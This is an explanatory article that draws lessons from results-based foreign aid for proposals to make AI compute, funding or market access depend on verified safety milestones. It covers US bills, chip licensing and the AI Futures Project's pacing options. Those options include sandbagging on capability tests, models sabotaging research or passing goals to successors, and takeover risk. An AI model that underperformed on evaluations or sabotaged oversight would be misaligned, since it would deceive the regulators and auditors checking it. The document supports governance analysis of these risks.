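# Lessons from results-based aid for tying AI funding or compute access to verified safety milestones

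## What is results-based aid, and how does a payment get released?

Results-based aid is foreign aid that a donor pays to a government only after the government has achieved agreed results and someone has checked them. The results may be children vaccinated, bridges repaired or pupils finishing school. Most other aid pays for inputs such as cement and salaries, or for promises of new policy, before anyone knows the results. The term is also used more loosely to include schemes that pay clinics, charities or companies. Donors have experimented with results-based aid since about 2000, and by 27 March 2026 the World Bank alone had 221 active operations of this kind, worth $68.4 billion, according to its *Program-for-Results Financing (PforR)*. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would similarly give a company money or computing capacity only after a check on the safety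 of its systems.

### Aid for promises

Donors turned to results-based aid after years of disappointment with aid given in return for promised reforms. In the 1980s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund began to lend large sums to governments that agreed to reform their economies, for instance by cutting tariffs, freeing prices or selling state companies. The money came in instalments, and the lender could hold one back if a reform was late. Economists call this conditionality. In *Payment by Results in Aid*, a review of the evidence for a Swedish expert group, Dijkstra (2023) reaches the usual conclusion that governments often failed to carry out the promised reforms or did so only cosmetically.

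Kenya's maize market is the best-known case. A state board had a monopoly on buying maize, protected by limits on private traders moving grain between districts. By 1987 the board's accumulated debts equalled 5% of the country's gross domestic product. O'Brien and Ryan (1999), in *Aid and Reform in Africa*, describe how the World Bank tried to use its loans to open this market. In the 1970s the Bank tried to loosen the controls a little through agricultural projects and failed. A reform loan in 1980 also failed. Under a second loan, in 1982, the government agreed to review maize marketing and act on the review. It did not, so the Bank held back $50 million for nine months, then paid in early 1984 after the government gave a new assurance. The government kept that assurance "only to the letter" and later brought the controls back. In April 1991, under another loan, a ministry allowed traders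 to move 44 bags, about one lorry load, without a permit. The maize board revoked the permission in July. The government revived the plan early in 1992, but the president cancelled it in November, citing drought, and the Bank then cancelled the loan's second instalment. The economist Paul Collier, whom O'Brien and Ryan quote, reckoned that Kenya had sold the Bank the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years and reversed it each time after the money arrived.

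Collier's remark is a little unfair to Kenya. Over the same two decades the government ended price controls and import licensing, and donors did sometimes stop paying. From November 1991 they froze more than $400 million. But wider evidence supports his point. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) reports that across 200 reform programmes of this type, the share of committed money that lenders paid out was unrelated to whether the government had carried out the reforms. Svensson calls this evidence preliminary and suggests the likely cause lies in the aid agencies. Once an agency has committed money to a country, it typically has no other use for it, and its staff answer more for spending the budget than for what the spending achieves. A government that understands this has little reason to carry out painful reforms.

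Around 2000 many donors tried budget support instead, which governments could spend as they liked if they met certain entry conditions and respected principles such as fair elections. According to Dijkstra, donors did not always insist on the entry conditions and soon returned to bargaining over promises. Many donor governments gave up on budget support around 2010, and some saw paying for results as an attractive alternative. They also had a domestic motive, since voters had grown more critical of aid budgets and a count of results is easy to show them. Dijkstra suspects that in health and education this motive often mattered more than making aid work better.

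Paying after results are achieved removes the need to trust a promise, but the agency still wants to spend its budget just as much.

### Who gets the money, and for what

Clist (2016) complains in *Payment By Results In Development Aid* that almost every donor that pays for results has invented its own vocabulary. The schemes differ mainly in who receives the money and what triggers payment.

In results-based aid in the strict sense, a donor pays a national government. For example, Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, has paid countries a set amount for each additional child vaccinated. In performance-based financing, the version common in health care, a donor or the country's own government pays clinics and hospitals for each service they deliver, often with an adjustment for quality. Clist describes a pilot in Burundi in which part of the income of health facilities and their workers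 depended on the number of services they provided.

Program-for-Results is a World Bank instrument dating from 2012. The Bank already had investment loans, paid out against records of spending, and policy loans, paid out when a government takes a specified policy action. Under Program-for-Results, it pays a government against disbursement-linked indicators, which are measures written into the agreement, each with a stated sum attached. Gelb and Hashmi (2014), in *The Anatomy of Program-for-Results*, examined the first four operations, worth $681 million together. Nepal could earn $30 million according to how many metres of bridge received major maintenance. Uruguay could earn $2.5 million by approving a plan for access to Montevideo's seaport. Only about 40% of the money depended on outputs (things delivered, like the bridges) or outcomes (changes further on, like girls moving up a school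 grade). The rest depended on single actions and on improvements in administration, which Tanzania's operation measured with a 49-item scorecard. A "result" can therefore be a document, and some of these operations overlap heavily with the older policy loans. The Bank pays for these steps because it wants to leave behind institutions that can maintain what was built, such as a road agency that can look after the bridges.

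Cash on Delivery aid is much simpler. Birdsall, Mahgoub and Savedoff (2010), in *Cash on Delivery*, proposed that a donor and a government agree on one measurable outcome and a fixed price per unit, after which the donor would leave the government to decide how to achieve it. In their primary schooling example, the donor pays $20 for each pupil who sits an approved test in the final year, up to the number enrolled in that year of school when the agreement begins, and $200 for each pupil beyond that number. If 100,000 pupils were enrolled at the start and 110,000 later sit the test, the government earns $2 million for the first 100,000 and another $2 million for the extra 10,000. The government must publish the scores, but they do not affect the payment, because paying for scores would tempt officials to falsify them. The donor pays for retesting in a random sample of schools to check the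 count, according to the Center for Global Development's *Application to Education*. The government may spend its earnings on anything. Britain and Ethiopia started the first programme modelled on the idea in 2010, for lower secondary schools, according to the Center for Global Development's *Outcome-Based Aid*.

### One indicator, from definition to payment

Suppose a donor wants more of a country's village water pumps to work. The country has 6,000 of them. (Country, pumps and figures are all invented.)

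The two sides first need to define "working", since even a pump that drips could count. They agree that a working pump fills a 20-litre can within two minutes on the day of an unannounced visit. According to training slides from Development Asia (2024), an indicator should be tangible, transparent, verifiable and under the government's control. This one does well on the first three criteria but only partly meets the fourth, because a drought can dry out a well that the ministry has maintained perfectly.

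The next step is to set the baseline. A survey before signing finds that 50% of the pumps work. If that figure is too low, the donor pays for pumps that were already running. A baseline can also mislead if the figure would have risen without the aid. Britain paid Rwanda for increases in the number of children sitting exams, but Clist finds that much of the payment seems to reflect the changing size of age groups.

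The target is 80% after three years, and the government receives $12 million for reaching it. If payment is all-or-nothing, the government receives nothing for a result below 80%. If payment is proportional, it receives $400,000 for each percentage point above 50, up to $12 million.

Then the two sides write a verification protocol, which sets the rules for checking the result. *Group Exercise*, a set of training slides by Osman Mirza, lists what belongs in it: how to calculate the indicator, what its terms mean, the baseline and target, whether partial achievement earns any payment, where the data come from, and who verifies them, how and by when. In the pump programme, the protocol names an engineering firm as verification agent, the body that checks the result before payment. The firm must visit 400 randomly chosen pumps within 60 days of the government's report, and its figure replaces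 the government's.

Three years later, the ministry reports that 81% of pumps work, but the engineers find water at only 296 of their 400 pumps, or 74%. The difference could be an honest mistake, since district offices may have counted pumps that they repaired in spring and that broke again by autumn. The donor pays $9.6 million for 24 points in the proportional version and nothing in the all-or-nothing version.

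| Share of pumps working, as verified | All-or-nothing payment | Proportional payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $0 | $4.0 million |
| 74% | $0 | $9.6 million |
| 79% | $0 | $11.6 million |
| 80% | $12 million | $12 million |
| 90% | $12 million | $12 million |

The step from 79% to 80% is worth $12 million in the version with a threshold and $400,000 in the other. Gelb and Hashmi point out that a threshold gives a government a strong reason to push when it is close to the target, but a weak one when the target looks out of reach. A ministry stuck at 60% with six months to go gains little by continuing. Thresholds also put pressure on verification, because when a country narrowly misses the target, both the country and the donor may want the verifier to be lenient or the target to be changed.

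The payment also depends on chance, because a sample of 400 pumps can only estimate the share that work to within about four percentage points. If exactly 80% of the country's pumps work, nearly half of all such samples will still show less than 80%, and in the all-or-nothing version the government then loses the whole $12 million. In the proportional version, a four-point underestimate costs it $1.6 million.

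In the first four Program-for-Results operations, most of the money was paid in proportion to the results achieved. All-or-nothing payment survives partly because some results cannot be partly achieved, such as Uruguay's approval of its seaport plan. There is also a theoretical argument for it. Clist cites work by the economist Botond Kőszegi in which a simple bonus-or-nothing contract is enough incentive for people who feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. It is unclear whether a finance ministry feels losses in that way.

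A real programme repeats this cycle many times. The first four operations had 27 indicators in total. Counting each year's check separately, there were about 84 decisions on whether to pay, with an average of $8.1 million depending on each.

### What the payer cannot see

All these arrangements respond to what economists call the principal-agent problem. The payer (the principal) cannot see how hard the recipient (the agent) works, and the two may want different things. The donor in the example can count pumps, but it cannot tell whether the ministry sent its best engineers or simply had a good year, and the minister might prefer to have the engineers work on a showpiece dam. Because the donor cannot observe the work, it pays for the result instead.

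How good a substitute this is depends on how much the recipient's effort changes its chance of being paid. Say a repair campaign would cost the ministry $3 million, and the $12 million payment is all-or-nothing. If the campaign raises the chance of reaching the 80% target from 30% to 70%, it adds 0.4 × $12 million, or $4.8 million, to the ministry's expected payment, and is worth doing for the money alone. If it raises the chance only from 5% to 20%, it adds $1.8 million, and the ministry would be better off financially without it. In general, for a payment *B*, a cost *c* and a chance of success that rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the campaign is worth doing for the money alone when (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *B* is greater than *c*.

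That rule assumes a recipient who does not mind risk. In Clist's example, such a recipient would value a 50% chance of $10 million at $5 million, but most aid recipients are more cautious and value it at less, sometimes much less. The payer must then offer more money or accept less effort. The recipient must also fund the work up front. Several organisations dropped out of bidding for the Girls' Education Challenge, a British fund, once they understood the payment terms, partly because of this need for upfront funding.

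The same arithmetic applies when donors in any sector choose what to pay for. A donor that funds pumps ultimately wants fewer sick children, and it could pay for that directly, leaving the ministry free to find the best method. But floods, food prices and vaccines also affect how many children fall ill, so the ministry's own work would have less effect on its chance of payment. Dijkstra observes that this risk often pushes donors back towards paying for activities and outputs, which the recipient can control, even though the recipient then loses the freedom to innovate that was supposed to be one of the attractions of results-based aid.

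Clist argues that a plain transfer is more efficient than paying for results when donor and recipient agree completely on how to use the money, because it avoids delay, uncertainty and the cost of verification. A ministry already determined to fix its pumps needs spare parts now, and gains nothing from waiting three years for an engineer to check the pumps. Paying for results is most useful where the two sides want different things. Dijkstra accepts this but adds that the less the recipient shares the payer's aim, the less its figures can be trusted, because there is a greater risk of gaming, which means raising the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure.

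Setting the price is difficult for a similar reason. Dijkstra, drawing on Clist, points out that donors like to pay for results because they do not know what work a result requires, but they need to know this to choose a sensible price. The ministry knows whether its broken pumps need new washers or new boreholes, but the donor has to guess, and may pay the price of a borehole for a pump that only needed a washer.

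An AI company has the same kind of information advantage over anyone who might reward it for being safe. The company would usually be a frontier developer, one that builds the most capable AI models. The reward might be money, permission to sell, or compute, which is the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. A frontier developer knows which safety tests it ran, which it skipped, how hard it looked for failures and what it would have done without any reward. A government or funder sees mostly what the developer chooses to show, and the developer also wants other things, such as customers and a lead over its rivals. Can a government or funder that knows so much less still set a condition that the developer will meet only by making its systems safer?

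## How could compute, money or market access be made to depend on AI safety?

A safety condition works only if the party that sets it controls compute, money or market access (permission to sell models) that the developer needs. Under conditional release, the developer gets one of these only after someone has verified a safety milestone, which is a safety result that the two sides defined in advance. As of December 2026, conditional release exists mainly in think tank proposals and bills before the US Congress.

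### Compute

Many developers rent compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud contract could set a deadline for a milestone, such as an outside audit of a model's behaviour. If the audit report were late, the cloud company would suspend the developer's accounts or withhold the next block of servers, which it can do remotely within minutes. But the cloud company usually sees how much compute a customer uses and not what for, so someone else would have to judge the milestone. It would also lose rent by enforcing the contract, and its motives may be mixed, since Google both supplies compute to Anthropic and sells rival models. SpaceX has already claimed a right to take back compute that it supplies to Anthropic. This approach would not work on a developer that owns its data centres, because no supplier could cut it off.

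Governments can act earlier, when the chips are sold. The US Commerce Department decides whether companies may export advanced AI chips to certain countries, and it can attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring the buyer to report which models it trains or to admit inspectors. An American company that builds a data centre in Texas needs no export licence, so this method covers only foreign developers and American data centres abroad. The government can refuse further shipments but cannot easily recover chips that have already arrived. Chips may also reach restricted countries despite the controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at hearings in December 2026 members of Congress questioned the head of Nvidia about chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed, which he said he had not known about.

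The US controls also serve a purpose other than rewarding safety, so a Chinese developer could not earn more chips by making its models safer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to close gaps in the controls and tighten those on chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead over China and gain time to manage the risks.

Controls built into chips would let a government withhold compute after the chips are delivered. In one possible design, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence. The regulator signs the licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching key in its hardware. The licence expires after, say, 90 days. If the developer has met its milestone by then, the regulator sends a new licence. Otherwise, the chip slows down or stops. Most chips already in data centres could not do this, and anyone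 who stole the regulator's key could license as many chips as they liked.

Other hardware would only measure what the chips are doing. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says in *How to pace the US frontier* that auditors could use network taps to check how a company divides its compute. The group thinks auditors working inside the companies would be enough for domestic rules, because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres. A rival state might, so agreements between countries would need equipment that is harder to tamper with. Some of that equipment still has to be invented or tested. The Institute for Progress recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, including one fully verifiable data centre.

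### Money

Grants are the closest match to aid. A foundation could pay a research team in instalments, with the second due once the team's method has found a flaw that an outside tester hid in a model. This condition would matter to university groups and charities, which depend on grants, but much less to a frontier developer with billions of dollars in sales.

A government can offer larger sums through tax breaks, loans or help with power supplies, and could make later instalments depend on a safety audit. Investors could set the same condition. Lawyers already know how to tie a very large investment to a milestone. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank said it would halve a planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI if OpenAI did not reorganise its corporate structure by the end of the year. But that condition protected SoftBank's own stake, and an investor would add a safety condition only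 if it cared about safety enough to risk the growth it was paying for.

Governments can also set conditions on the AI models they buy. One blueprint for federal AI law includes a "procurement gate", under which agencies would buy only models that had passed an assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such a gate depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model before the requirement could be effective.

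### Market access

Governments hold most of the power over market access. They can require approval before release, as most countries do for medicines. The developer submits its model and the evidence that it is safe, evaluators test the model, and an agency decides whether customers may have it. Certification divides the work among more organizations. An accredited body issues a certificate, and a law, an insurer or a large customer requires it. A certificate can expire, so the developer has to keep qualifying for it.

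Trade rules would apply the same idea to imports. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the developer for refusing. A big market can influence foreign developers this way, although those that dislike the terms can stay out.

All these methods take effect when a model goes on sale. Before then, a company can get a lot of use from it, for instance by having it write code and run experiments for the next model. A rule about sales does not cover that work, and it is the work that worries the AI Futures Project most.

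### Four ways to slow AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The AI Futures Project responded in August with four options for the United States alone. It defines pacing as influencing when AI above a given level of capability appears. It is mainly concerned that AI systems could permanently escape human control.

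The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies are not allowed to improve their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference (running finished models to answer requests) for outside customers, leaving none for training. Some progress would continue, since engineers could still make inference more efficient and companies could stockpile data for later training. The group regards a pause as a stopgap, and would consider skipping it if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away.

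Compute floors would let training resume on a small scale. A compute floor requires a developer to devote a minimum share of its compute to a given use. The group gives the example of 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would use 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research, though it could donate some of those 25,000 to outside safety charities. It could use the remaining 5,000 to make its models more capable.

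The 70% floor keeps revenue coming in, but it has two loopholes. An outside firm could use the company's models to produce training data and sell the data back, or the company could train on its records of customers' conversations. The group would ban both. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the company followed the bans and that its customers were real.

The government would also track how capable the models were and adjust the floors to match. One candidate measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into a single figure. Companies would then have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to bring out any hidden ability.

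The 25% floor would seem to require someone to decide what counts as safety research. The group expects a regulator to do this badly, because the company knows far more about its own research and most projects mix safety work with product work. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also a better product.

The group's answer, which it credits to the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, is to require companies to publish the research they do on their safety chips. If a company used those chips to find a way of training stronger models, it would pay for all the compute, and its competitors would get the method for free. It would do better to keep such work on its 5,000 unrestricted chips. The auditor would only need to check that the company had published the research, not judge what it was for.

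If a company had to publish everything, it would keep its best code and methods out of the safety experiments, and researchers might then learn little about its real models. The group therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went on capabilities. Companies would publish results and code by default, with exceptions agreed in advance for code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would require them to publish anything that advanced capabilities. The floor would rise towards 25% only once the rules seemed to be producing safety progress.

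Publication removes a reason to cheat, but it doesn't encourage a company to choose useful safety research. A company that resented the floor could meet it by running large, dull experiments and publishing them all. The group also describes an alternative it considers competitive, in which auditors do check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company's main models would gain from it.

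Another option, which the group would use instead of compute floors, is to limit which models can take part in AI research. A company would have to wait at least, say, nine months after training a model before using it for that purpose. The newest model could not help build its successor, which would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to the next one. The public would probably have each model before the company's own researchers could use it. The rule would be most restrictive if AI research were speeding up fast, because nine months would then be a long time. People who doubt that this will happen could accept the rule as a very small burden. But auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and judge whether it counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, unless the exemptions proved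 too easy to abuse.

The group would most prefer a cap on risk, if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors, each with the access of an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to keep it below the cap, for example a 1% existential risk per month. The company would argue its side with a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show a system is safe enough for a stated use.

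The 1% comes from an illustration. The group imagines that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and that there are three frontier companies. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%.

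If regulation stretched the same period to 30 months, a steady 1% a month would add up to about 60%, and the ceiling would have to fall below 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. A monthly limit therefore controls the total only if someone also limits the number of months. The group admits that the figure is extraordinarily high in any case, and notes for comparison that the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

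The ceiling's advantage is that a company could meet it in any way that worked. It might choose an architecture that is ten times less efficient but safer, or withdraw a model that it caught misbehaving. Fixed compute shares reward neither, and most of the extra time they provide comes early, when models are less dangerous and also less useful for safety research. But the ceiling relies on risk estimates, which are judgements, whereas an auditor can check compute shares by counting chips. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The ceiling might also do little for research that is useful only in the long run.

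### Slowing down only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress responded to the same letter more cautiously. It considers the evidence for rapid automation of AI research fairly good, but says much less is known about how far automation would speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. It therefore defines pacing as an if-then rule. The government specifies which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government encourages it to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer through safer models or better defences in society.

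Nothing has to slow down until a company crosses a threshold, and even afterwards AI might improve much faster than it does now. The Institute hopes this will let opposing camps agree, since someone who thinks the threshold is unreachable loses nothing by accepting it. But the camps would have to agree on when a company had crossed it, which could be difficult. Anthropic's own tests suggest that capabilities began to improve faster with its Mythos models, the Institute notes, while tests by the independent group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

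For now, the Institute proposes preparing, including by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines on managing rapid improvement. Its criteria for any measure include that it impose little burden if the danger never appears and that it not systematically disadvantage cautious companies. The second criterion matters for conditional release because a careful company that applied for permission first could lose customers to one that delayed or avoided the process.

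### What the US government has asked for

In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

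The White House added deadlines in early December. According to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

The accord resembles the reform promises that governments made to the World Bank in the 1980s, except that there is no instalment to withhold. It still has some force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. That advice suggests that breaking a promise could be awkward for a company even if no law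 required it to keep the promise.

Congress has three main proposals, none of them law as of 4 December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to conditional release. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service.

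The SAFE AI Act goes further. In November its sponsors published an outline that includes civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal and external use, so a company could not avoid the test by keeping a model to itself. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development. That wording seems broad enough to allow something like the AI Futures Project's compute floors. The emergency power would take effect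 almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait" given the speed of AI progress.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original in July, with requirements that varied by developer size and included independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A June draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have to undergo checks but not reach any particular federal level of safety.

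A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Anthropic has drafted a proposal to let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Under MONITOR, a model whose safety is unknown stays off the market until someone approves it, whereas under a rule like Anthropic's it goes on sale unless someone can show a danger of that size.

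Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Rewards, permissions and penalties

Aid agreements that pay per unit, like the proportional version of the pump programme, reward progress. A developer gets a permission by meeting a minimum standard and gains nothing by exceeding it. A penalty takes something away from a developer caught breaking a rule.

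Requiring permission to release a model can give developers a very strong incentive to meet the minimum safety standard, but little incentive to exceed it. Suppose that releasing a new model is worth $2 billion to a developer, and that $100 million of safety work would raise its chance of approval from 60% to 90%. The work adds 0.3 × $2 billion, or $600 million, to the developer's expected earnings. If approval were already 98% likely, another $100 million of work might make the model much safer but raise the chance of approval only to 99%. That increase is worth $20 million, so the developer has no commercial reason to do the work unless customers or courts provide one. A donor would have to pay a very large sum to match the first incentive, while a regulator can create it without spending anything on the reward. To get more than the minimum, however, the regulator would have to keep raising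 the standard or pay developers to exceed it.

Most of the AI proposals set permissions or minimum requirements. Approval under MONITOR is a permission, as are the safety standards in SAFE, which adds fines and liability. The AI Futures Project's compute floors and nine-month rule are minimum requirements. Its risk ceiling is a partial exception, because each safety improvement gives a company more room under the ceiling to develop more capable models. The Institute for Progress discusses encouraging companies to move resources, which could mean paying them, but doesn't specify a method. It recommends prizes for better verification technology, funded by philanthropists and run by CAISI. These would reward progress in the tools for checking AI, not in the safety of any developer's models.

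| Part of an aid agreement | Nearest counterpart in the AI proposals |
|---|---|
| Payer | Usually the US government |
| Recipient | A frontier developer |
| Reward | Permission to release a model or continue research |
| Indicator | Share of compute, age of research models, or estimated monthly risk |
| Baseline | None: the same minimum applies wherever a company starts |
| Target | For example 70% and 25% of compute, nine months, or 1% a month |
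| Price per unit of progress | None |
| Verification agent | Auditors, independent verification organisations or government evaluators |
| Second check on the verifier | No clear counterpart, though averaging several assessors comes close |

The missing baseline is less of a problem here than in aid, because a regulator that sets a minimum standard doesn't pay companies that already meet it. But without a baseline, it is hard to know whether the standard changed anything.

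The indicators are a bigger departure from results-based aid, which pays for results instead of inputs. Compute is an input, and a company could devote a quarter of its chips to safety research for years and learn nothing that made its models safer. The AI Futures Project chose compute shares because auditors can check them, but calls them imperfect proxies for lower risk.

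## Did paying for results improve results in aid?

Paying for results has improved some results in aid, usually by a small amount. Most of the evidence comes from clinics, and much of it cannot separate the effect of tying payment to results from the effect of the extra money.

Dijkstra looked for studies from every sector except the environment. She found 867 publications and kept 48, which offered new evidence or reviewed existing evidence. Of these, 29 concern health and only five concern education. She concludes that paying for results has worked in some cases, but that it is far from certain to work in general and even less certain to be worth its cost.

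Ogundeji and colleagues' review of health studies, which Dijkstra discusses, found that 70% of the measured results improved, but the improvements were very small. Studies with weaker designs were 24 times more likely than randomised trials to find an improvement. Measures of activity also improved more than measures of health.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, covered 59 studies in its 2021 review *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of healthcare services*. Compared with business as usual, paying for performance probably increased the supply of health workers, medicines and equipment. It may also have slightly improved patients' health and the quality of care, but Cochrane rated the evidence for this as low certainty. The effects on how many people used the services were mixed. Only one study evaluated results-based aid in the strict sense. Its results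 were among the best, but Cochrane warns that a single study could be misleading.

In *Payment by results in international development*, Clist (2018) examined eight projects that paid governments or charities for results. The projects, which Britain had wholly or partly funded, were worth about £1.7 billion in total, and their range of success and failure was much like that of other aid. In Pakistan, for example, charities earned money for providing reproductive health services, but most indicators were no better than in comparison areas, and some were worse. This surprised the British aid department, because the programme's own data had looked good. The full record may be worse than this suggests, since Clist could include only projects that someone had evaluated. Britain ended a malaria programme in Tanzania on suspicion of fraud, and there is no robust evidence about its effects.

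None of the eight projects was a full trial of Cash on Delivery aid, with large payments over many years for an important outcome, so supporters can say the idea is still untested. Clist thinks it naive to blame donors for this, because the practical and political limits that spoil other aid also apply to results-based aid. A government that paid AI developers for safety would also have limits, so a design that works only with an ideal payer isn't much use.

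The World Bank's Program-for-Results has a similar problem. In 2016 the Bank's evaluators examined the first 27 operations. It was too early to judge their effects, but the Bank tended to choose easy targets, some of them routine actions, to be sure of paying out. Dom and colleagues evaluated three education operations in 2021. Nepal's had 84 indicators, and only 0.1% of the money depended on what pupils learned. In Tanzania the share was 9%. The operations brought some gains, such as a more even spread of teachers across Mozambique's lower primary schools, but Dijkstra considers their overall effect limited.

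### Rwanda and Central America

The best-known trial took place in Rwanda. In 2006 the government began to pay health centres for 14 services on top of their normal budgets. A centre earned $4.59 for each birth it handled, 92 cents for each child who completed a course of vaccinations and 37 cents for each woman who made four prenatal visits. Inspectors from the district hospital also gave each centre a quality score between 0 and 1. The government multiplied these payments by that score, so a centre that scored 0.8 lost a fifth of them.

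*Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda* (Basinga, Gertler and colleagues, 2011) compared 80 centres that joined the scheme in 2006 with 86 that had to wait almost two years. Every three months, the waiting centres received extra money equal to the average amount the other centres had earned, so the two groups had about the same resources and differed mainly in whether they had to earn them.

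Births in health centres rose by 23%, or about eight percentage points from a baseline of 35%. Preventive check-ups rose by 56% for children under two and by 132% for those aged two to four. Prenatal care moved somewhat closer to the national guidelines. But the scheme had no effect on the share of women who made four prenatal visits or the share of children with all their vaccinations. Basinga and colleagues conclude that it worked best for services that paid well and took little effort. A nurse can encourage a woman who is already at the clinic to give birth there. To make four prenatal visits, a woman has to come early in pregnancy and keep coming back, and the centre earned only 37 cents when she did.

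The researchers assigned districts to the two groups by tossing a coin, but the government then redrew the district boundaries. The researchers had to switch eight districts to the other group, so the assignment was not purely random. Some of the 132% rise may also have been catching up, because at the start only about 8% of the older children near the paid centres had had a recent check-up, compared with 14% near the others.

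Britain's payments to Rwanda for pupils sitting exams were much less successful. The scheme ran from 2011 to 2015 and also rewarded improvements in teachers' English. Independent evaluators found that the payments had no consistent effect on how many pupils completed school. Clist considers this finding particularly strong because the evaluators' statistical model was remarkably accurate on data they had not used to build it. Rwanda's government already wanted more children in school, the sums were small and the agreement was short. The English test changed from year to year, so Britain could not measure the progress it was paying for. A twin project in Ethiopia had no clear effect either.

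The Salud Mesoamerica Initiative did much better. It works in poor areas of seven Central American countries and the Mexican state of Chiapas, with money from the Gates Foundation, the Carlos Slim Foundation and Spain. The initiative and each government split the cost of a health programme equally. A government that meets its targets gets a 25% bonus, which it can spend on health as it likes. Dijkstra reports that five of the eight governments met their first set of targets and the other three made significant progress.

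In El Salvador, Bernal and colleagues found that preventive care for mothers and children rose by 42% in municipalities under this scheme and by 20% in those that received conventional aid, relative to municipalities with only national funding. The government hired more staff and invested in more clinics in the places that counted towards its bonus, but health workers did not become more productive. The condition seems to have worked by changing where the government spent its money. A reward for safety could similarly lead managers at an AI company to move chips and researchers from product work to safety.

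More resources did not always improve care. In the first 18 months, more of the participating health facilities had the antibiotics needed for newborns with sepsis, a dangerous infection, but a smaller share of these babies received the right antibiotics. The facilities could buy antibiotics faster than staff could learn to diagnose sepsis.

### The same money without conditions

Suppose a donor pays the clinics in one district for each birth they handle, and the share of births in clinics rises from 40% to 52%. In a second district, which gets no new money, the share rises from 40% to 43%. The payments appear to have added nine percentage points. But suppose a third district gets the same money with no conditions, and its share rises from 40% to 50%. Then the money explains seven of the nine points and the condition only two. (The districts are invented.)

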